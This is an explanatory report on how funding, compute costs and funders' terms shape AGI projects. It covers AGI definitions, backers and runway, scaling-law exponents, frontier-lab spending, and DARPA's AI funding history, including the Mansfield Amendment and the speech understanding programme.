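# How Funding and Institutional Support Shape Progress in Artificial General Intelligence Projects

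## AGI projects, their funders and their claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most of the intellectual work people can do, including learning tasks that are new to it. Researchers have tried to build one since the 1950s. Few could pay for the work themselves, so they have had to persuade foundations, armed forces, computer companies, investors and customers to support it. Many project teams have announced that they were close to succeeding. Some said afterwards that they had lacked only money, which is sometimes plausible but usually hard to check.

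### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it describes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book in 2007. Their definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to solve problems that nobody had foreseen when the system was created.

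Later definitions set different standards for AGI. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay, using general systems that learn jobs as people do. Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted this as their working goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) because they thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and on that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's definition, one of many listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is far more demanding than Nilsson's and requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

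Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This produces a profile rather than a single pass mark. It could show, for example, that a system beats most people at reasoning but falls below the median at learning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range. The paper credits the scheme with treating generality explicitly, but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and notes that those decisions remain tied to DeepMind. Because a project could lower the standard after making a claim, or a critic could raise it, it is fair to judge each claim by the definition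 its maker held at the time.

### Which efforts count as AGI projects

An AGI project is an organised effort whose stated aim is general machine intelligence, whatever name its members used at the time, so the definition includes work from before 1997. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of US government support for computing, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop proceeded on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Most of the field later turned to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Government programmes often combined general and narrow aims, and this history includes them only because of their general aims.

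In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to count active AGI projects. They included groups that called their work AGI and groups trying to build human-level intelligence or superintelligence under another name. They left out work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's language models, unless the group said it was trying to build AGI. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, including Cyc, OpenCog, DeepMind and OpenAI. About half were in private companies. The largest project had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest.

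The survey counted a project as active if it had a publication, a website update or a blog post within three years, even one that showed no technical progress, since the work might be going on in private. It set aside a separate group that announced a focus on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it. Being counted as active is therefore not evidence of delivery, which here means what a project's system has demonstrably done, as distinct from designs, code or spending.

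### Who pays, and what they expect

A backer is a person or organisation that gives a project money, computing power, staff or legal shelter. Money may be the smaller part of this support. In 1957 Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In exchange, McCarthy and Minsky agreed to help supervise six graduate students.

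Philanthropic funders do not require a product. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 to the Dartmouth workshop, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, though one of its directors, Robert Morison, doubted the plan and pressed the organisers to invite a wider range of people. Research grants likewise pay for a line of inquiry, and their funders expect publications, trained students and some account of how the money was spent. In its first ten to fifteen years of funding AI, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave its main university laboratories nearly as much freedom as a grant would have.

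A government contract funds something the agency wants. In 1971, DARPA began its Speech Understanding Research programme, committing $3 million a year for five years to systems that could follow continuous speech. Cyc began in an industrial consortium, in which several companies pool their contributions and expect technology they can all use.

A parent company funds a project from its own profits and wants results that serve its business. It can also withdraw its support without anyone else's agreement. IBM sent researchers to Dartmouth and afterwards welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The best-known example today is Google's ownership of DeepMind.

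Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them for much more, so they need a reason to expect growth. Suppliers and the public now also buy shares in frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon's investment came with an agreement that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's chips. Amazon therefore gained a customer as well as shares. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

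Customers want a service that works now, and most have no stake in whether it leads to AGI. The project gives up no ownership in return for their money. Revenue figures need careful reading because laboratories often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, a run rate of $24 billion, while Verdict puts its actual revenue for 2025 at $13.1 billion.

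Lenders want interest and repayment whatever the research yields. OpenAI had an unused bank credit line of about $4.7 billion in March (OpenAI, 2026). Like debt, long contracts for computing power commit a company to payments whatever its research yields. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

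### Runway, milestones and forecasts

Runway is the time a project can continue on the cash it holds at its present rate of spending. A team with $6 million that spends $500,000 a month has a year of runway. The calculation is less simple for a large laboratory. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million for the preceding six months. If its cash fell at the rate of that loss, it would last about eighty years. If one instead spreads the $518 billion evenly over ten years and assumes no revenue, the same cash would last a little over two years. Neither figure is a forecast, and they differ only because of which costs and income one counts.

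A milestone is an intermediate result, agreed in advance, on which further funding or a judgement of progress depends. Amazon made $35 billion of its promised $50 billion conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The wording of the test matters as much as the target. DARPA's speech programme aimed to recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, but nobody had settled the details of testing at the start. Five years later HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. Some DARPA managers still judged the programme a failure, and the agency dropped the planned second phase. When DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed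 on the evaluation methods in advance.

A near-completion claim is a project's statement that it will reach its main goal soon or that only limited work remains. For example, a founder might tell investors that the design is finished and two years of programming remain. A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met, as in "we could have it in five years if someone gave us $10 million".

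An unconditional forecast of AGI by a certain date is easy to confuse with one that depends on funding. The unconditional forecast is wrong if the date passes without AGI. But if a forecast depends on a project receiving $10 million and the money never arrives, the forecast is untested, and nobody can say whether it was right. A forecast that requires only "adequate funding", with no figure, is even harder to test, because any amount that fails to produce AGI can later be called inadequate.

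### From money to results and back

AGI projects spend money on staff and computing power to produce results, and those results, together with promises of more, attract further funding. OpenAI described a similar loop in its March 2026 funding announcement, saying that more computing power makes better models, better models make better products, and the resulting revenue pays for more computing power. That description leaves out promises, but the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised equals about five years of revenue at the rate it then reported, so its investors were paying largely for results they expected later.

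This cycle can fail at any stage. Sometimes a project lacks staff or machines from the start. James and Janet Baker took up speech recognition as graduate students at Rockefeller University but found no experts in the subject or suitable computers there, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA was funding such work. Other projects get funding but don't produce the expected results. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing Program, but the contractors struggled to meet the main milestones because the AI techniques fell short or did not fit into larger systems.

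A project with good results may also raise less money than it wants. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its autumn funding round raised $15 billion, against a target of up to $30 billion. Investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) said the company had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It accepted $1.25 trillion as enthusiasm for AI companies faded, though this was still well above its March valuation. Kahn (2026) describes another risk in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which is that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while it must keep paying for computing power.

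The effect of a break in funding depends on how widely it spreads. When Exxon left the speech recognition business in the early 1980s, its subsidiary Verbex lost its backer, but research continued elsewhere. In a funding contraction, money falls across a whole field or market, and a project can lose its income even if its own work hasn't changed. "AI winters" are periods of reduced funding and interest in AI, though historians dispute their dates and depth.

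### Why funding and progress rise together

Well-funded projects often make more progress than poorly funded ones, but this alone does not show that the funding caused the progress. Success attracts money, so the progress may have led to the funding instead. For example, OpenAI reached $1 billion in revenue within a year of launching ChatGPT, and much larger investments followed. Funding and progress may also both rise because of something else, most obviously the falling price of computing.

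The Bakers' later career shows how hard it is to separate these causes. After their doctorates in 1975, they wrote a program at IBM that recognised continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it took roughly an hour to decode one sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, simpler products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. Late in 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech recognition, and they sold a quarter of the company's stock to Seagate Technologies to pay for expansion. Dragon released its continuous-speech product in July 1997. IBM, which had far more money, released its own the following month after a crash programme.

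That two firms with such different resources released their products within weeks of each other suggests that faster computers determined much of the timing. Dragon's contracts still mattered, because they helped it survive and improve its methods until computers were fast enough. A chart would show Dragon's funding and technical progress rising together, but not how long the product would have taken without the contracts.

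Changes in funding that had little to do with the quality of the research provide better evidence. In 1969, amid public unease about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of direct use to the armed forces. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but demands for tangible results grew. The episode is therefore more useful for studying the terms of funding than the amount.

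Fitzgerald and colleagues could count only projects that had left a public trace, so they may have missed teams that ran out of money before publishing anything. They also warn that a project's size is an imperfect guide to its ability to build AGI, because talent, management and the soundness of the technical approach matter too.

### Timeline

- 1956: The Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence meets.
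- 1962: DARPA, then called ARPA, opens the office that will fund most US research on AI.
- 1973: James Lighthill delivers a sceptical report on AI to Britain's research council.
- 1982: Japan launches its Fifth Generation computer project.
- 1983: DARPA announces the Strategic Computing Program.
- 1984: Work begins on Cyc.
- 2001: Webmind, the company behind an attempt at general machine intelligence led by Ben Goertzel, closes.
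- 2010: DeepMind starts up in London.
- 2015: OpenAI begins as a non-profit laboratory.
- 2026: OpenAI raises $122 billion in March, and Anthropic's shares start trading in November.

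## What money buys: staff, computing power and time

An AGI project can easily calculate its wage bill from an estimate of the amount of work. Computing power is harder to budget for because each further improvement costs more than the last.

### Staff and runway

If a project needs W person-years of work and each person-year costs b, including salary, taxes, office space and equipment, the project needs W × b in cash. For example, 60 person-years at $200,000 each cost $12 million.

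Team size does not appear in this formula. A team of n people needs W/n years to finish and spends n × b a year, so with M in the bank its runway is M/(n × b) years. That is long enough only if M is at least W × b, whatever the value of n. The table shows what happens if the project has $9 million, three quarters of what it needs.

| Team size | Time needed | Runway | Work done when the cash runs out |
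|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 years | 4.5 years | 45 person-years |
| 20 | 3 years | 2.25 years | 45 person-years |
| 30 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 45 person-years |

All three teams stop with 15 person-years of work left, and the larger ones stop sooner. Hiring quickly may still make sense if an early demonstration would attract new money. Hiring slowly leaves more time for the team to find another backer or for computers to improve, as they did for Dragon Systems in the 1990s.

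The formula also assumes that thirty people do three times as much as ten, which ignores the time they spend keeping each other informed. Suppose each colleague takes up 1% of everyone else's working time. Ten people then need 6.6 years and $13.2 million to do the same 60 person-years of useful work, while thirty people need 2.8 years and $16.9 million. Beyond about fifty people, each recruit takes more time from the others than he or she adds. The 1% is illustrative, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may also limit progress in automated research, even with millions of virtual researchers.

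A wrong estimate of W can do more damage than poor coordination. Nobody has finished an AGI, so the estimate can't be based on a completed project. If the true figure is 120 person-years, the $12 million project will be half done when its money runs out, even if its managers believe it is nearly complete. Even at Cyc, where the main expense was people entering knowledge by hand, the cost of a person-year was far easier to estimate than the number of person-years needed.

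The formula fails if the approach cannot produce general intelligence. The money still pays for staff, code and publications, so the project's early years may closely resemble those of a sound one. A backer who thinks the approach has a one in ten chance of working is paying $12 million for that chance, and doubling the budget doesn't necessarily raise the odds.

### Diminishing returns to computing power

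Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure their prediction error, or loss, by how unlikely the model thought the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They found that the error fell smoothly as they increased model size, data and training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers now usually write the relationship with compute as:

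L(C) = L0 + kC^(−a)

Here L is the prediction error and C is training compute. L0 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, kC^(−a), is the reducible error. The constant k sets its scale, and the exponent a determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

Reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, so halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.050, which makes that factor 2^20, or about a million. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the reducible error.

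Later estimates of the exponent a are mostly higher, partly because Kaplan and colleagues left L0 out of their formula, although they expected the error to level off above zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this omission can make the exponent look less than half its true size. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same training data gave 0.044 without L0 and 0.065 with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) obtained 0.093 and cites 0.154 from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study.

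| Exponent a | Estimate | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.044 | *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | about 7 million times as much |
| 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | about 1 million times |
| 0.065 | *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, with floor | about 43,000 times |
| 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues, with floor | about 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | Chinchilla study, with floor | about 90 times |

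The five figures in the last column don't all describe the same improvement. If a model's error is 3.0 and there is no floor, halving the reducible error brings the total down to 1.5. With a floor of 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used, only 1.1 is reducible, and halving that brings the total down to 2.45. The studies also used different data and split text into tokens differently.

The exponent may also change with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* found that a curve with two slopes described its results better, with an exponent of about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. A project that extrapolated from its cheap early experiments would then overestimate the gains from an expensive run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models and notes that, with a small exponent, even a large increase in compute may reduce the error only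 modestly.

The formula also does not predict the level of error at which a model becomes able to do a particular job. But a laboratory can measure a trend on small runs and use the formula to estimate how much the next tenfold increase in spending will change the error. A project that has not yet built its design at any scale has no such trend to show a backer.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

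The cost of a given amount of training falls over time. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a project with a fixed budget would have to wait about 35 years to afford a million times more compute.

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, an effect researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year while chips improve as above, the wait shrinks to about nine years, or to about five if it falls to a tenth each year.

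Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient vary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that after 8.4 months a developer needed only half as much compute to match an earlier result, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The study's 95% confidence interval for this halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about three times a year from the cost of running models rather than training them, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and allowing for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

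Other methods give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and estimated a gain of about six times a year, or nine times (range 3 to 40) among models with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about 60 times a year. It tracks the least training compute any model has used to match a given capability, so it describes how quickly followers catch up.

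Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess for the growth rate was ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he said he might answer differently on another day. Companies often do not disclose training compute, and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. His earlier work also assumed that every laboratory's software was equally good at any given time, which Parker Whitfill has argued could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

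Researchers also disagree about what caused the gains. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, including text written by other models. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes to models and datasets since 2019 and found that most of the progress in pretraining came from data. However, they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

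Gundlach and colleagues tested the algorithms directly by removing or replacing one modern component at a time in a small Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Most of the components saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced it less than tenfold. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high level of error and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute typically used by a notable model in 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Most of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against data.

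If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better algorithms have helped rich laboratories much more than poor ones. They estimate that algorithms brought a gain of perhaps 20 times over a decade at very small scales, less than the 32 times they attribute to hardware. But their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. MIRI's high estimate also suggests that a small laboratory can progress quickly when others have already shown what works.

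### What the largest developers spend

Leading models cost more to build even though computing power has become cheaper, because companies have increased the size of their training runs faster than prices have fallen. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million training run would cost about $1.2 billion two years later.

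Epoch AI assumed that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Running 70,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $420 million.

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a company runs experiments, prepares synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread part of the cost over several years.

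*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the estimate for OpenAI with figures from two Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs took up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Over the year studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. A project that budgeted only for the final run might therefore need four to ten times that amount.

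A follower should be able to skip some experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and most of MiniMax's lead disappears without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

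The final training run can shrink while total spending rises. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, and put OpenAI's projected research computing costs for 2025 at about $9 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

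The companies that own most of the data centres spend far more. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

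Much of the equipment serves cloud customers and existing products and will stay in use for years, so these are not AGI research budgets. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reported that Google's cloud business had sales of $20 billion in one quarter. Meta has no cloud business of that kind, and its shares fell more than 6% when it raised its spending plans.

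Even companies with this much money have to wait for equipment. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Charles Fitzgerald. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

### Money or ideas

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first but later held them back. In his view, the breakthroughs came from general methods, above all search and learning, that could use more computation as it became cheaper. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Sutton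 saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's account does not imply that the project with the most money will win. The extra computation he describes comes mainly from falling prices, which help everyone. It benefits only methods that can use it, and people had to invent those methods first. His examples are also all successes, so they do not show how many general methods failed despite more computation.

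Sutton does not regard today's language models as a clear example of his own lesson. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said they use massive computation but also absorb large amounts of human knowledge, and may run out of data. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. His main objection is that a language model learns what people say rather than what happens when it acts, and that it does not adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience, and pointed to their gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works. He added that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice.

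Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, also considers language models the wrong path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict events, then use those predictions to plan. If he is right, more money for larger language models would improve them without producing AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now puts more weight on new ideas than he once did. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research would follow. His own company had raised $3 billion by then, so he evidently expected that research to need substantial funding.

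Recent test results support parts of both positions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, models not specially trained to reason improved by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The acceleration therefore coincided with a new method, and spending more on larger versions of the old models might not have produced it. But reasoning models also cost more to run, and their developers kept increasing their research budgets.

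Sutton can cite the success of reinforcement learning in these systems, though they started from the language models he considers a poor foundation. The results fit LeCun's view less well, because language models have kept improving. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 166 on the index in September 2026, although it still trailed a Claude model on software engineering. The index does not settle either man's main objection, because a company can raise its score by training a new model even if none of its models learn from experience while in use.

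Money and ideas are also hard to separate because testing an idea may be expensive. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A poorly funded laboratory may thus miss a good idea whose advantage doesn't show in small experiments.

A shortage of compute is not always decisive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, which makes it harder for those two to run experiments, train large models and serve customers. Yet DeepSeek, also Chinese, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. It did so within months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, so it already knew the approach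 could work.

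## How funders' terms change what is researched

Two projects with the same budget may do different research because funders attach terms to their money. A funder chooses whom to fund and how long they can work before a review. It may also ask for a particular application, regular reports or a test. DARPA changed most of these terms between 1962 and the late 1970s while funding many of the same laboratories, so its history is useful for comparing the effects of different terms, although AI itself was changing too.

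### DARPA's early funding

DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office opened in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. Its managers often approached researchers instead of waiting for applications. Edward Feigenbaum, later a leading developer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), recalled that Licklider visited him at Berkeley to suggest a DARPA-funded AI project. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom the Good Science Project quotes, describe this as the office's usual style in the 1960s and 1970s, when a manager might telephone a researcher and ask whether he or she wanted to do a project for the agency.

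The office's directors also chose their own successors, according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old specialist in computer graphics. Sutherland picked Robert Taylor, and Taylor brought in Lawrence Roberts. The people deciding which research to support therefore knew the field and many of the researchers in it.

DARPA concentrated its money on a few institutions. The National Research Council describes two tiers, with MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at the top and at least nine other universities below them. At MIT, most of DARPA's early support came through Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at once. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. Stanford received a larger allocation in 1965, which paid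 for better computers and five team projects.

This freedom still had a military justification. Licklider argued that AI was essential to advanced command-and-control systems, and DARPA places Project MAC within a wider programme of command-and-control research. But the purpose was broad enough to cover theorem proving, language, pattern recognition and many other subjects. Researchers could follow a problem from one subject into another, and the AI centres attracted growing numbers of graduate students. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon later said that nothing like DARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings".

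The same arrangement made it hard for outsiders to get funding. An article in Communications of the ACM describes early AI as a Cold War project centred on a few well-connected people. Nobody can say how many good ideas DARPA missed this way, because researchers its managers never approached left no rejected applications to count.

The stated application for SRI's robot Shakey guided the research only loosely. SRI set out to build machines that could gather information in a hostile environment, but to make Shakey work, its researchers had to study planning, language and vision. Some of their methods, such as the STRIPS planning system, outlasted the robot. When DARPA's expectations changed, SRI faced heavy criticism despite these results. DARPA moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report in Britain and a similar American review.

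### A separate budget and the Mansfield Amendment

Much of DARPA's early AI money came through larger projects such as Project MAC. Under Roberts, who ran the office from the late 1960s until 1973, AI became a formal programme with its own budget line and subprogrammes. Officials and members of Congress could now see what the agency was spending on AI and ask why. Researchers also had to write more interim reports. Roberts (1989) describes much of the office's work through his dealings with Congress over budgets in *Lawrence G. Roberts Interview*.

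The Mansfield Amendment of November 1969 required Defense Department research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) that the department had given its reviewers no criteria for applying this test, so decisions depended on the reviewer. Army headquarters restored 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had rejected. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 physics projects, but its final review rejected 47.

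The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 were to receive a total of $8.8 million that year, about 2% of the money available for research. DARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified none of its projects.

The amendment therefore ended no DARPA AI project in that first review. It could still affect what researchers proposed, because project managers now had to state in writing how each piece of research served a military function. GAO also questioned some work DARPA had kept, including a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioural science, which GAO thought might belong to the National Science Foundation. Managers who expected such questions had a reason to prefer work that was easy to defend.

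The pressure increased under George Heilmeier, who had become DARPA's director by 1975. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office the year before, told the heads of the main AI laboratories that the agency no longer wanted to fund open-ended AI research. It had spent more than $50 million on AI over more than a decade, and its leaders wanted to know what the armed forces had gained. The overall AI budget would stay the same for the time being, but it now had to pay for applications as well. Heilmeier's list of useful tasks included reading Morse code through noise, detecting key words in speech and helping with sonar.

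In August 1975 DARPA officials told John McCarthy at Stanford that his proposal cost much more than they had available. They said headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning because work on understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence problems, but they liked the new direction of his computer vision research. DARPA could thus change the balance of a laboratory's work without choosing its methods or closing it.

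Licklider opposed much of this redirection, but he also thought that his office had too little contact with the people who were supposed to use its results, and that useful programming ideas took far too long to reach ordinary software. He proposed adding engineers, companies and military laboratories to the programme while continuing to pursue major scientific advances. The best argument for requiring an application is that researchers who never meet a user may not discover which of their problems matter. This argument is weaker for a subject such as formal reasoning, where any use may be many years away.

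### The Speech Understanding Research programme

DARPA had already tried funding AI research with a fixed target. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts said that the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought it was impossible to make a computer understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject.

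Reddy, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system also had to make fewer than 10% semantic errors, so it could mishear a word if it still understood the request. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Reddy writes of "many" speakers, but the National Research Council says the advisers wanted a limited number.

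The programme cost $3 million a year, and Roberts intended to follow its first five years with another five. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, System Development Corporation, and Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. They had to report their progress much more often than Project MAC's researchers would have expected. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976), for example, was the fifth quarterly report on a two-year contract worth $1,041,261.

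At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and Bolt Beranek and Newman demonstrated Hear What I Mean. Nobody tested the system that SRI and System Development Corporation had built together. HARPY came closest to the target, but its result was disputed because the details of testing had not been settled.

Those details could decide the result. Recognizing speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary is much easier if the grammar allows only ten of those words at any point in a sentence than if it allows hundreds. The choice of speakers also matters, since a system may do well with familiar voices but badly with new ones.

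After DARPA dropped the second phase, Licklider said that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". He thought DARPA had been right to stimulate the field but that it was too early to push for a working product. Other observers saw the cancellation as a warning against imposing short-term milestones on a young subject. Their criticism has some merit, but the programme may have met its 1,000-word target. With clearer tests, DARPA would at least have known whether the programme had succeeded before cancelling it.

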